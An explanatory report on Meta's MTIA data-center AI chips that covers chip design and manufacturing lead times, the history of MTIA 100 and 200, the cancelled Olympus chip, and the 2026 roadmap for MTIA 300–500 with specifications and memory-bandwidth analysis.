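# Meta's six-month chip cadence and the MTIA deployment schedule through 2027

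## How a data-center AI chip is designed, made and installed

The Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) is a family of AI chips that Meta develops for its own data centers. In March 2026, Meta announced four new generations of the chip and said it could release one every six months or less. It put the industry's usual interval at one to two years (Meta, 2026). Whether a company can keep to such a schedule depends on how long each step in making a chip takes and how many steps can overlap.

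### What the chip has to do

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results. An ordinary processor can do this too, but an accelerator does far more of it at once. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia and AMD sell.

Training and inference make different demands on an accelerator. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by running large amounts of data through it. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of very large models as a job for many accelerators working in step over very fast networks. Inference runs the finished model to answer a request, such as choosing which video to show someone next, and the operator mostly cares about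 how fast each answer comes back and what it costs.

The type of model matters as much. Meta's ranking and recommendation models choose which posts and ads each user sees, and they work as a funnel. *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang et al., 2025) describes a first model that cuts millions of candidates to between 10,000 and 100,000, a second that leaves a few hundred, and a last one that puts those in order. These models consist mostly of embedding tables, which hold a learned row of numbers for each item, such as a post. To serve a request, the chip looks up scattered rows in these tables and then does fairly little arithmetic. For training, engineers have to spread the tables over many chips, which then constantly exchange data. Meta (2026) reported that the tables can hold over 99% of a model's parameters and that communication between accelerators is the bottleneck in training.

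A large language model, the kind of generative model behind chatbots, places different demands on the chip. It first processes the user's whole prompt at once (the prefill phase), at a speed that depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. It then produces the answer one token, or word fragment, at a time (the decode phase), and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for every token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such chips, therefore treats sustained memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor, as the factor that determines decode speed.

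Meta ran into this limit with its second-generation chip. Coburn and colleagues used the chip to run Llama2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. Prefill met its target of 600 milliseconds, but decode missed its target of 60 milliseconds per token. At two bytes per parameter the model fills 14 gigabytes, and the chip's main memory delivers about 205 gigabytes per second. By this rough calculation, reading the parameters once takes about 68 milliseconds, so faster arithmetic would not have met the decode target.

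One remedy is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the compute silicon. It is much faster than the memory Meta used, but Meta had left it out because it costs more and draws more power. The other remedy is to write each number with fewer bits. FP16 is a 16-bit format, FP8 and MX8 use eight bits, and MX4 uses four; in the MX formats, a block of numbers shares one scaling factor. Going from 16 bits to eight would halve the 68 milliseconds above, and it also lets a chip do more operations per second. However, using fewer bits reduces precision, and converting between formats can cancel some of the speed gain. On Meta's second-generation chip, matrix multiplication ran twice as fast with 8-bit integers as with FP16, but only about 1.6 times as fast once Coburn and colleagues included the conversion. Meta kept most of its recommendation models in FP16.

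### From forecast to finished design

Work on a chip starts with a forecast of which models the company will be running when the chip arrives. According to Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), hardware often reaches production two years after that forecast, and by then the workloads may have shifted substantially. For example, engineers designed the second-generation MTIA chip for recommendation models before ChatGPT set off the boom in language models.

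Architects then decide how many compute units the chip will have, how much memory and of what kind, and how fast its links to other chips will be. They also decide whether to make it as one piece of silicon or from chiplets, small pieces that each have one function and share a package. With chiplets, designers can replace the compute part and keep the networking part, and they can choose a suitable process node for each. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometers, and a newer one fits more transistors into the same area. Meta moved from a 7-nanometer node for its first chip to a 5-nanometer node for its second, and the number of logic gates rose from 1.12 billion to 2.35 billion on a die only 13% larger.

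Next, engineers write out the chip's logic in a specialized programming language. Physical design turns that logic into a layout, with a position for every gate and a route for every wire. At the same time, engineers verify the design by simulating it to find errors before anyone pays for silicon. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people in the field by a maker of chip-design software, found that verification takes roughly half of project time and that most projects run late.

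Several companies usually share the work. The chip designer decides what the chip should do. A design partner contributes engineering that the designer lacks, typically in physical design, high-speed links and packaging. The foundry manufactures other companies' designs in its own factories. For MTIA, Meta is the designer, Broadcom is the design partner and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the foundry. Memory makers supply the HBM.

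### Tape-out, manufacture and packaging

Tape-out is the point at which the designer sends the finished design to the foundry. A Reuters story from March 2025, which Asharq Al-Awsat carried as *Meta Begins Testing its First in-house AI Training Chip*, reported that a tape-out typically costs tens of millions of dollars and takes three to six months. That duration evidently includes the foundry's work on the first samples, so some reports use "tape-out" to mean only the handoff, while others include the months of work that follow.

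Most of those months go into processing the wafers, the silicon discs on which the foundry builds many copies of the chip layer by layer. *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, a 2021 explainer by Yinug for the US chip industry association, reported up to 1,400 process steps, which took about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Cutting up the wafers, packaging the chips and testing them could add another six weeks, for a total of up to 26. The trade association ECIA allows four to eight weeks for assembly and test.

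Packaging used to mean little more than putting a chip in a protective case with electrical contacts. It is more demanding for an AI chip because the compute chiplets and HBM stacks have to sit on a common base with very dense wiring between them. TSMC's best-known technology for this is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). According to TweakTown's *TSMC can't keep up with AI chip demand*, TSMC is shorter of advanced packaging capacity than of wafer capacity, so a designer who has secured wafers may still have to wait for packaging.

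### First silicon, and what happens when it has a fault

The first working samples from the factory are called first silicon. Engineers power them up, run test programs and then try real models. This can go quickly if the software is ready beforehand. Microsoft's *Maia 200*, a post about its own inference chip, reports that models were running within days of the first packaged part's arrival. Finding the bugs takes longer. *Meta to put AI chip into production in September* (Paul, Cherney and Nellis, July 2026) reports that Meta took six weeks to test one of its new chips and found no major issues. The article calls this relatively quick, so six weeks is probably not a safe figure to plan with.

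First silicon is rarely good enough for production. In the Siemens EDA survey, only 5% of respondents on projects of this kind reported that theirs was, down from 14.4% in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives a historical figure of around 30%. The survey changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so the recent drop is better established than the long decline. It also covers many kinds of chip and has no specific data on Meta's.

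The cost of fixing a chip fault depends on where it is. Faults cost least to fix when engineers can work around them in firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. Coburn and colleagues describe one such fault from 2024, when Meta's second-generation chip was already serving users. In a stress test at full load, about 1% of servers lost their connection to a chip, and about 0.1% of production servers running certain models had a similar problem. The cause was a deadlock: a control processor on the chip was waiting for data from the server's memory, the reply was stuck behind earlier transfers, and those transfers were waiting for the control processor. Meta's engineers removed the deadlock with a firmware update that moved the data into the chip's own memory.

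If no workaround exists, the designer has to correct the layout and have the chip manufactured again, which is called a respin. The company has to pay for another tape-out and wait perhaps another three to six months. If it plans to release a chip every six months, a single respin can take up the whole interval. In the worst case the company gives up on the chip, as Meta once did at about this stage.

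### Volume production, racks and software

Once the samples pass, the foundry can make the chip in large numbers if the designer has reserved capacity. Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* reported in early 2026 that TSMC's customers had to pay about six months before manufacturing started. Fabrication and packaging then took four to six months. A designer therefore commits to quantities up to a year before delivery, quite possibly before first silicon has shown that the chip works. Early output may also be low. Yinug estimates that raising the yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) and the volume takes around 24 weeks.

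The finished chips go onto boards, the boards into chassis, and the chassis into racks, which are cabinets that supply power, cooling and network connections. Meta's rack for its second-generation chip held 72 accelerators, with two chips on each board, twelve boards in each chassis and three chassis in the rack (Meta, 2024). Meta set the initial power budget for these racks from small-scale tests, then cut it by nearly 40% after six months in production.

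An installed chip is useful only once models run well on it, which requires kernels. Meta (2026) describes these as small programs that translate a model's operations into instructions for one specific chip. A new chip needs new or adapted kernels, and the number grows with every type of chip and model in the fleet. Coburn and colleagues followed one of Meta's five most important recommendation models through this process. On first trial, the second-generation chip delivered half as much performance per dollar of total cost as the GPUs it was to replace. Eight months later, at launch, it delivered 1.8 times as much. Over the same period, the arithmetic the model needed per sample grew almost sevenfold.

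Reusing software from an earlier chip shortens this process considerably. Because the second generation could use code from the first, Meta had its traffic running on the new chip within days and went from first silicon to running production models in 16 regions in under nine months.

Companies rarely publish how long architecture and physical design take, but a rough estimate is possible. The tape-out takes three to six months and going from first silicon to production takes nine, for a total of 12 to 15 months. Subtracting that from a total of two years leaves nine to 12 months for everything before tape-out. These figures come from different chips, so the result is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

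### Cadence and lead time

Lead time is how long one chip takes from the start of design to mass deployment. Cadence is the interval between one chip's release and the next. The two are easy to confuse, but a company can release a chip every six months although each one takes two years, as long as it starts a new one every six months:

| Chip | Design starts | Mass deployment |
|---|---|---|
| A | January, year 1 | January, year 3 |
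| B | July, year 1 | July, year 3 |
| C | January, year 2 | January, year 4 |
| D | July, year 2 | July, year 4 |

By the end of year 2 this company has four chips in development, the lead time divided by the cadence, and it has to staff and pay for all of them. It also needs longer than six months to apply what it learns from a chip. When chip A enters service in January of year 3, chip D is already six months into its design. The first chip that can take full account of A's performance is one that starts then and arrives in year 5. A short cadence lets engineers make changes more often, but to base any one chip on a more recent forecast, they need a way to revise part of its design late.

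### Four milestones that reports mix up

News about MTIA uses similar-sounding terms for stages that can be many months apart. A chip "in testing" exists as samples, and Meta may still find a fault that sends it back to the factory. "Manufacturing" means the foundry has started on volume orders, but finished chips are still four to six months away, according to Culpium's figures. "Mass deployment" comes later still, when large numbers of chips are installed in working data centers.

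The phrase "in production" is the most confusing because it has two meanings. It can mean that a chip is already doing real work in data centers, though possibly in small numbers, or that manufacturing has begun, in which case there may not yet be any in data centers outside of tests. Meta used the first meaning in March 2026, when it wrote that MTIA 300 was in production for training recommendation models. Paul and colleagues used the second four months later, when they reported that another MTIA chip would go into production in September.

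## Meta's first MTIA chips and the pace before 2026

Meta designed its first MTIA chip in 2020 but had no MTIA chip in wide use until 2024. In between, it called off a large rollout, bought Nvidia GPUs instead, and developed a second chip to do the job it had intended for the first.

### The rollout Meta cancelled in 2022

Until 2022, Meta ran most of its AI on ordinary processors (CPUs). It had also started using its own inference chip, according to Reuters' *Inside Meta's scramble to catch up on AI* (2023), which draws on an internal memo and interviews with 12 people familiar with the changes. By 2021, this combination had proved slower and less efficient than GPUs, which could also run more kinds of model. Executives cancelled a large-scale rollout of the chip planned for 2022 and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs that year. Reuters later reported, in a story Interaksyon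 carried in March 2025, that the chip had failed in a small test deployment, so Meta had already paid for the design and the first samples.

The change of course also meant overhauling Meta's data centers, because GPUs draw more power than CPUs and need fast links to one another. Reuters reported that the data centers needed liquid cooling and 24 to 32 times as much networking capacity, and that Meta paused or cancelled planned construction at four sites. The overhaul added about $4 billion a quarter to the company's capital spending.

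Meta declined to comment on whether it had abandoned a chip, but the chip in question was very probably MTIA 100, which Meta first called MTIA v1. Reuters reporters Paul and Nellis made that connection in May 2023, when Meta published details of MTIA v1. TechInsights' *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders* also treats the two as the same chip, with work starting in 2020 and a full rollout planned for 2022. Coburn and colleagues at Meta call MTIA 100 "experimental", which fits a chip that never went into wide use.

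### MTIA 100: small chips for recommendation models

Meta announced MTIA 100 on May 18, 2023, and its engineers presented a paper on the chip that year at ISCA, a conference on computer architecture. Meta designed the chip to run inference for ranking and recommendation models. According to The Star's *Meta announces AI training and inference chip project* (2023), Joel Coburn, one of the engineers, said that GPUs ran Meta's real models inefficiently even after a lot of software work, which made the GPUs "challenging and expensive to deploy in practice".

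Meta designed a small, low-power chip and put twelve of them in each server. Each chip had 64 processing elements in an eight-by-eight grid, and each element had its own small memory and circuits for matrix arithmetic. The elements shared 128 megabytes of fast on-chip memory. LPDDR, a cheaper and slower kind of memory outside the chip, held everything else, including the large embedding tables.

Meta's *MTIA v1* (2023) compares the MTIA 100 chip with a GPU and another inference accelerator on five recommendation models. MTIA 100 did more work per watt on the simple and medium-sized models, but only about half as much as the GPU on the most complex one. Meta attributed the shortfall to software, which it had not yet optimized for models of that size.

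The research firm SemiAnalysis asked around and concluded that Meta had probably compared MTIA 100 with a GPU from Nvidia's older Ampere generation. Against Nvidia's newer chips, it found, MTIA 100 would lose on performance per watt in most workloads. Ampere is arguably the fairer comparison for a chip designed in 2020, but by the time Meta announced MTIA 100 in 2023, it could buy the newer GPUs, and most of the chip's advantage had gone.

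### MTIA 200: the first chip in wide use

Meta announced MTIA 200, also called MTIA 2i, on April 10, 2024. It had the same purpose and the same basic layout as MTIA 100, but Meta had enlarged or sped up nearly every part. These are the main figures from Coburn and colleagues:

| | MTIA 100 | MTIA 200 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC process node | 7 nm | 5 nm |
| Clock speed | 0.8 GHz | 1.35 GHz |
| Peak speed, 8-bit integers (trillion operations per second) | 102 | 354 |
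| Peak speed, FP16 (trillion operations per second) | 51 | 177 |
| Shared on-chip memory | 128 MB | 256 MB |
| On-chip memory bandwidth | 0.8 TB/s | 2.7 TB/s |
| Off-chip memory | 32–64 GB | 64–128 GB |
| Off-chip memory bandwidth | 176 GB/s | 205 GB/s |
| Typical power | 25 W | 65 W |

On-chip bandwidth more than tripled, while off-chip bandwidth rose by only 16%, so the design depended on keeping the data in use on the chip. That works for many recommendation models, but large language models do not fit on the chip.

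On four important models, Meta measured three times the performance of MTIA 100 with the newer chip. Much of this gain came from letting the chip draw more power. The whole system's performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.5.

When Meta announced the chip, it was already serving production models in the company's data centers, according to Meta's *Introducing Our Next Generation Infrastructure for AI*. Getting there from first silicon had taken less than nine months, so the first samples probably came back around the middle of 2023.

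### How long the intervals were

The time between chips depends on which events one counts:

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Design of MTIA 100 (2020) | Its announcement (May 2023) | About 3 years |
| Announcement of MTIA 100 (May 2023) | Announcement of MTIA 200 (April 2024) | 11 months |
| Planned rollout of MTIA 100 (2022) | MTIA 200 in service (by April 2024) | Roughly 1 to 2 years |
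| Announcement of MTIA 200 (April 2024) | Announcement of MTIA 300 (March 2026) | 23 months |

The 11-month interval makes the program look faster than it was, because Meta did not announce MTIA 100 until after it had cancelled the rollout. The 23-month interval is a better guide, since both MTIA 200 and MTIA 300 were already in service when Meta announced them. It is near the upper end of the one to two years that Meta calls usual for the industry. Releasing a chip every six months would be almost four times as fast as releasing one every 23 months.

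### What it took to bring MTIA 200 into production

Coburn and colleagues presented their paper on MTIA 200 at ISCA in 2025. Much of it covers problems that Meta's engineers had not foreseen or could solve only once they had the finished chip.

The most serious problem was memory errors. Data-center memory normally has an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores a few extra bits with the data so that the system can detect and repair a flipped bit. LPDDR has no built-in support for ECC. MTIA 200's memory controller could provide it, but inefficiently. When the engineers designed the chip, they had no large-scale data on how often LPDDR fails, so they left open whether to switch ECC on. Ranking estimates probabilities, so perhaps nobody would notice an occasional error.

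Coburn and colleagues found memory errors on 24% of the first 1,700 servers, usually on just one card per server. They then injected errors and found that a single flipped bit in the wrong place, such as an index into an embedding table, could corrupt a model's output. They considered protecting only the most sensitive data, which was a poor trade-off, and tried checking for corruption in software, which took too much computing. Product teams had alarms for problems such as a sudden drop in ad revenue, but this many errors would have overwhelmed the people responding, so Meta switched on ECC for everything and accepted a 10–15% loss of throughput.

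It recovered some of that by running the chip faster. The original design called for 1.1 GHz. The engineers ran ten kinds of test on about 3,000 chips at 1.1, 1.25 and 1.35 GHz and found that hardly any more failed at the highest speed. The 23% faster clock raised throughput by 5–20%, depending on the model.

Meta also benefited from controlling the chips' low-level software. In 2024, it released 23 firmware updates across its entire MTIA 200 fleet, compared with one or two a year for the GPUs it buys. A normal rollout takes 18 days, but in an emergency Meta can update every chip within three hours. This control let Meta remove a deadlock that cut chips off from their servers, so it didn't have to wait for new silicon.

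During the eight months it took to launch one important advertising model, some of the gains also came from changing the model to suit the chip. The model's developers wanted to triple one set of inputs, but the intermediate results would no longer have fit in on-chip memory, and throughput would have fallen by 90%. The engineers rejected the change and found that adding two small layers improved the model's quality by a similar amount. They also merged two jobs that had been interfering with each other, which cut the response time for the slowest 1% of requests from 99 to 86 milliseconds.

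The measurements for this model start around the beginning of 2024, so it probably went into production that summer, some months after Meta announced that the chip was in service. An MTIA chip's deployment date is therefore better read as the start of a process. Some of the work carries over to the next chip, but Meta spends the most effort on the models that earn the most money, which also change the fastest.

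### Savings, and features that went unused

For the models that Meta moved to MTIA 200, the total cost of ownership (buying and running the hardware) was on average 44% lower than with GPUs, or about 1.8 times as much work per dollar. Coburn and colleagues report individual results for nine models, which range from 1.33 to 2.1 times as much work per dollar as with GPUs. These figures account for the loss from ECC.

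MTIA 200 did more work per watt than the GPUs on five of the nine models and less on the other four, and the average was almost exactly even. Most of the saving therefore probably comes from cheaper hardware rather than lower electricity use.

The 44% warrants caution because Coburn and colleagues do not name the GPU, so it is hard to tell how MTIA 200 would compare with a newer one. The average also covers only models that Meta chose to launch on MTIA 200, and the company could keep any that suited the chip poorly on GPUs. Still, Meta tested the chip on live traffic, running the same models on both kinds of hardware in the same regions, and compared measures ranging from response times to ad revenue. I expect the size of the advantage to vary with the GPU, but there is little reason to doubt that Meta saved money.

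The paper also has evidence on how well Meta could forecast what its models would need. One feature of the chip could double the speed of matrix arithmetic by skipping some of a model's parameters, but Meta rarely used it because it made many recommendation models less accurate. Another feature compressed parameters to save memory, but it worked poorly on the 16-bit numbers that most of the models kept using. The chip could, however, run two new types of recommendation model that Meta developed only after freezing the design, partly because each processing element included a general-purpose core alongside its specialized circuits. This flexibility made up for some of what Meta had failed to forecast, but not for the arrival of large language models.

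### The attempt at a training chip

When Meta canceled its first chip rollout in 2022, it also began planning a more ambitious chip that could do both training and inference. Reuters reported in April 2023 that the project was due to finish around 2025. MTIA 200, an inference-only chip, must have been close to first silicon when that report came out, so Meta was already working on more than one chip at a time.

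Reuters reported in March 2025 (via Interaksyon) that Meta had begun a small test deployment of its first training chip, made by TSMC. Executives wanted to start training on Meta's own chips by 2026, first for recommendation models and later for generative AI. Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, described the chip program so far as a "walk, crawl, run situation".

The chip in that test was presumably MTIA 300, Meta's first training chip (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026, *MTIA 300*). If so, it went from the test to production use in a year at most. If it also grew out of the project Meta planned in 2022, the whole effort took three to four years. Meta met its target for recommendation models, but a chip for training large generative models proved much harder.

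In February 2026, The Information reported that Meta had run into problems designing its chips. According to Çıtak's (2026) summary of the story, *Meta scraps advanced AI training chip after design roadblocks*, Meta had scrapped its most advanced training chip and was turning to a simpler one. Sherwood News calls the scrapped chip Olympus.

Public responses at the time did not settle whether this was true. On March 4, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said the company still planned to develop chips for training, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Develop Custom Chips to Train Its AI Models* (2026). Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that the MTIA road map was "alive and well" and that Broadcom was shipping chips, Sherwood News reported. Both statements could be true even if Meta had cancelled Olympus. *Meta unveils plans for batch of in-house AI chips* (Cherney,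 2026), a Reuters story from March 11, reported only that Meta "has struggled" to make a training chip for generative AI.

In September 2026, Yee Jiun Song, Meta's vice president of engineering, confirmed that Meta had cancelled Olympus and said cost was one of the main reasons, according to 杨's article *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A chip for both training and inference might cost about 30% more, which Song called completely unacceptable for data centers that use several gigawatts.

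Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin (2026), in *Meta’s Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset*, give a less flattering account. They report that the system and package design was too aggressive and the software was far from ready. Olympus was also supposed to use GPU technology from Rivos, a startup Meta bought in 2025 for more than $2.5 billion. The two explanations are compatible, since an ambitious package is likely to be expensive. But Song is responsible for the program and has an obvious reason to emphasize cost, while Ma and colleagues are openly critical of how Meta runs its infrastructure teams. Cost and technical trouble probably both played a part.

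Meta had planned Olympus for 2028 or 2029, so cancelling it did not remove a chip from the schedule through 2027. Meta also cancelled Olympus at an earlier stage than in the 2022 cancellation, when it already had working chips in a test deployment. Such cancellations can still slow down later chips. Ma and colleagues report that suppliers lose faith when Meta cancels designs they had won, and that some prefer to concentrate on Amazon's or Google's designs.

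### What Meta was running in early March 2026

By March 2026, Meta had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips. It did not break the number down by generation, but most were almost certainly MTIA 200. A Meta server with 24 of these chips performs about as well as one with eight GPUs, so 300,000 chips would do the work of roughly 100,000 GPUs on the models that suit them.

Nearly all of that work was inference for ranking and recommendation. Li said in March that Meta had deployed its own chips at the largest scale for these tasks, Bloomberg reported. MTIA 300 had only recently added training for recommendation models. Meta had tested MTIA with language models such as Llama, but it still depended on outside suppliers for generative AI. It had just agreed to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips from Nvidia and AMD.

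## The March 2026 announcement: four chips and their dates

Meta announced its plan in two posts on March 11, 2026, a few weeks after its deals with Nvidia and AMD and the report that it had scrapped Olympus. One was a long technical post by Yee Jiun Song and four other engineers, and the other was a shorter newsroom post for general readers. Both cover the same four chips, MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500, but they differ in how they word the six-month claim and which dates they give.

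### What Meta promised about six months

Meta wrote in the technical post that it had "built the capability to ship a new chip roughly every six months", and in the newsroom post that it had "developed the capacity to release ours every six months or less". The newsroom wording is stronger because "roughly" allows a gap of seven months, which "or less" rules out.

In both posts, though, Meta says that it can release a chip every six months, not that it will. If the next chip weren't enough of an improvement, for example, Meta could wait nine months without contradicting either post. The dates Meta gave for individual chips are easier to check.

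Reporters mostly described the ability as a plan. Cherney reported that Meta "plans to release the new chips at six-month intervals", and Paul and colleagues repeated in July that it planned a chip about every six months through 2027. That is a fair reading, since Song explained to Cherney why Meta wanted those intervals. The Decoder's *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips to cut inference costs* described a development cycle of roughly six months for each generation, which confuses the time between releases with the time it takes to develop a chip. Griffin and Ludlow reported in *Meta preparing to deploy four new homegrown chips to handle AI*, a Bloomberg story from the same day, that Song's team typically needs two years to get from design to production.

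Meta gave two reasons for the pace. In the technical post, it argued that AI models change faster than chips do, and that frequent releases let its engineers respond sooner to new kinds of model and use new memory, packaging and process nodes as they arrive. Song told Cherney that the reason was how fast Meta was building data centers. Rapid construction helps explain how Meta could deploy a new chip every six months, because it always has new halls to fill and doesn't have to remove working hardware. But Meta could fill those halls with more of the same chip, so the reason for a new design each time has to be the changing models.

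### The dates Meta gave

MTIA 300 was already in production for training recommendation models. Meta had finished testing MTIA 400 in its labs and was "on the path to deploying it", but gave no date. It scheduled mass deployment of MTIA 450 for early 2027 and MTIA 500 for 2027.

Song was more specific with Griffin and Ludlow, telling them that Meta was building the chips in parallel and that MTIA 450 would arrive early in 2027, with MTIA 500 six months later. That points to the third quarter of 2027 for MTIA 500, but *Meta Bares MTIA Roadmap, Accelerates NPU Development* (2026), an analysis by xpu.pub, a site that covers AI chips, put it in late 2027. By September 2026, 杨 was reporting the first half of 2027 for MTIA 450 and the end of 2027 for MTIA 500.

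The March dates are only just consistent with a six-month cadence. MTIA 300 was in use in March 2026, and three more chips were to follow by the third quarter of 2027, about 18 months later, which averages one every six months. Meta did not say in either post when MTIA 300 had entered production, so the true average may be longer. Even spacing would put MTIA 400's mass deployment around September 2026, but Meta gave no date for it. Song gave a figure only for the interval between MTIA 450 and MTIA 500.

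The phrase "four chips in two years" also allows a pace slower than one chip every six months. In its newsroom post, Meta promised the four generations "within the next two years", or by March 2028. In its technical post, it scheduled all the deployments for 2026 or 2027, and Griffin and Ludlow give the end of 2027 as the deadline. One of the four chips was already in service, so Meta had almost 22 months to deploy the other three and could have met the 2027 deadline with a chip every seven months.

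If each chip takes two years, Meta must have started designing MTIA 450 around early 2025 and MTIA 500 later that year, so the projects it announced were already well under way. Meta could still change them. Song told Griffin and Ludlow that AI had sped up remarkably in the previous two or three months and that his team was "constantly looking at our road maps".

The Decoder reported that MTIA 400 was already going into data centers, which put the chip further along than Meta had. It also gave 2027 as the year of mass production for MTIA 450 and 500, whereas Meta had given it as the year of mass deployment. Finished chips arrive several months after manufacturing starts, so a chip that Meta wants to install in large numbers in early 2027 has to enter manufacturing in 2026.

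### The specifications

Meta published a table of specifications with its technical post. The Decoder reproduced it in full, as did Zuhair, in *Meta ‘Sprays Out’ Four MTIA AI Chips in Two Years*. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's new MTIA lineup joins hyperscalers' unified push for dedicated inferencing chips* has most of it, without the rows on networking. The three copies agree wherever they overlap. The table below combines their figures with the dates from March:

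| | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported code name | – | Iris | Arke | Astrid |
| Intended workload | Training of ranking and recommendation models | General | Generative AI inference | Generative AI inference |
| Status or date in March 2026 | In production | Lab tests finished, no date | Mass deployment in early 2027 | Mass deployment in 2027, six months after MTIA 450 |
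| BF16 compute (PFLOPS) | 0.6 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |
| FP8 or MX8 compute (PFLOPS) | 1.2 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| MX4 compute (PFLOPS) | – | 12 | 21 | 30 |
| HBM capacity (GB) | 216 | 288 | 288 | 384–512 |
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 6.1 | 9.2 | 18.4 | 27.6 |
| Power of one module (W) | 800 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,700 |
| Chips in a scale-up domain | 16 | 72 | 72 | 72 |

One PFLOPS is a quadrillion arithmetic operations per second. BF16 is a 16-bit number format that covers a wider range than FP16, at lower precision. The power figure is the thermal design power, which is the heat the cooling system must be able to remove. The scale-up domain is the group of chips joined by the fastest links, so they can work nearly as one machine on a model too large for a single chip.

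The figures fit the percentages that Meta gave in the text of its post:

| Meta's statement | From the table |
|---|---|
| MTIA 400 has 400% more FP8 compute than MTIA 300 | 6 / 1.2 = 5 |
| MTIA 400 has 51% more HBM bandwidth than MTIA 300 | 9.2 / 6.1 = 1.51 |
| MTIA 450 has twice the HBM bandwidth of MTIA 400 | 18.4 / 9.2 = 2 |
| MTIA 450 has 75% more MX4 compute than MTIA 400 | 21 / 12 = 1.75 |
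| MTIA 450 does six times as much in MX4 as in BF16 | 21 / 3.5 = 6 |
| MTIA 500 has 50% more HBM bandwidth than MTIA 450 | 27.6 / 18.4 = 1.5 |
| MTIA 500 has 43% more MX4 compute than MTIA 450 | 30 / 21 = 1.43 |
| MTIA 500 has up to 80% more HBM capacity than MTIA 450 | 512 / 288 = 1.78 |

Meta presented MTIA 400 in August 2026 at Hot Chips, an industry conference. ServeTheHome's *Meta’s MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports the same 12 PFLOPS at four bits and the same 72-chip domain as the March announcement, but a slightly higher memory bandwidth of 9.4 TB/s.

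The figures for MTIA 500 are the least certain. ServeTheHome's earlier article, *Meta Outlines New MTIA Accelerator Roadmap for its Next-Gen AI Compute Mix*, notes that the 512 GB version depends on HBM development going as expected. With 384 GB, the memory increase over MTIA 450 would be only a third. At Hot Chips, Meta also suggested that MTIA 500 might go beyond 72 chips in a domain.

All four chips are a different class of hardware from those Meta had installed by the hundreds of thousands. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts internally developed AI chips for inference workloads* (2026) lists MTIA 200 at 90 watts, so one MTIA 500 would draw as much power as 19 of them. Power also rises within the new series. The chips alone in a 72-chip scale-up domain, which fits in one rack, need about 86 kilowatts with MTIA 400 and 122 with MTIA 500.

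### Where the 4.5-fold and 25-fold increases come from

According to Meta, MTIA 500 has 4.5 times the HBM bandwidth and 25 times the compute of MTIA 300. The bandwidth rises by a factor of 1.51, then 2, then 1.5, which multiply to about 4.5.

The 25 compares two number formats. Meta took the MX8 figure for MTIA 300, which is 1.2 PFLOPS, and the MX4 figure for MTIA 500, which is 30. Meta disclosed this in brackets, but most of the coverage left it out. The increase breaks down as follows:

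| Step | Factor |
|---|---|
| MTIA 300 to MTIA 400, both in MX8 | 5 |
| MX8 to MX4 on MTIA 400 | 2 |
| MTIA 400 to MTIA 450, both in MX4 | 1.75 |
| MTIA 450 to MTIA 500, both in MX4 | 1.43 |
| Total | 25 |

The gain is much smaller within a single format. In MX8, compute rises 8.3 times, from 1.2 to 10 PFLOPS, and it rises by the same factor in BF16. In MX4, it rises 2.5 times from MTIA 400 to MTIA 500 (1.75 × 1.43). The 25-fold figure therefore applies to a model that runs in eight bits on MTIA 300 and can run in four on MTIA 500 without giving noticeably worse answers. Meta wrote that its own low-precision formats preserve model quality. On MTIA 200, however, it had kept most of its recommendation models at 16 bits, so those models may gain much less from MX4 than language models.

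Most of the gain in compute within the same number format comes between MTIA 300 and MTIA 400. MTIA 400 has two compute chiplets instead of one and delivers five times the compute in every format the two chips share. MTIA 450 and MTIA 500 together add only 67% in MX8 and BF16. Compute per watt in MX8 follows a similar pattern, more than tripling from MTIA 300 to MTIA 400, staying flat with MTIA 450 and rising by 18% with MTIA 500.

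MTIA 450 has the same memory capacity and scale-up domain as MTIA 400, and only 17% more 8-bit and 16-bit compute. The big changes are in memory bandwidth and four-bit arithmetic. xpu.pub describes Meta's approach as less comprehensive updates at a faster rate, which seems right for these two chips. Meta's six-month releases are therefore not directly comparable with a vendor's releases every one or two years, which may each bring a larger change.

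### Why memory bandwidth comes first

Meta called HBM bandwidth the most important factor in generative AI inference, since a chip must reread a language model's parameters for every token. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026), a paper on storing model parameters outside the accelerator, gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model, which takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter. The chip reads less than 1.4 GB of other data per token.

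Dividing the size of the model by the memory bandwidth gives the shortest possible time per token. With eight bits per parameter the model shrinks to 70 GB, and with four bits to about 35 GB. If one chip serves one user, the results in milliseconds per token are:

| | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | 23.0 | 11.5 | no MX4 |
| MTIA 400 | 15.2 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| MTIA 450 | 7.6 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
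| MTIA 500 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

Generating each token takes 140 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. At its peak BF16 speed, MTIA 400 could do them in about 0.05 milliseconds, compared with 15.2 milliseconds to read the parameters. Doubling the chip's bandwidth, as Meta did with MTIA 450, could therefore halve this user's wait, while doubling its compute would make almost no difference.

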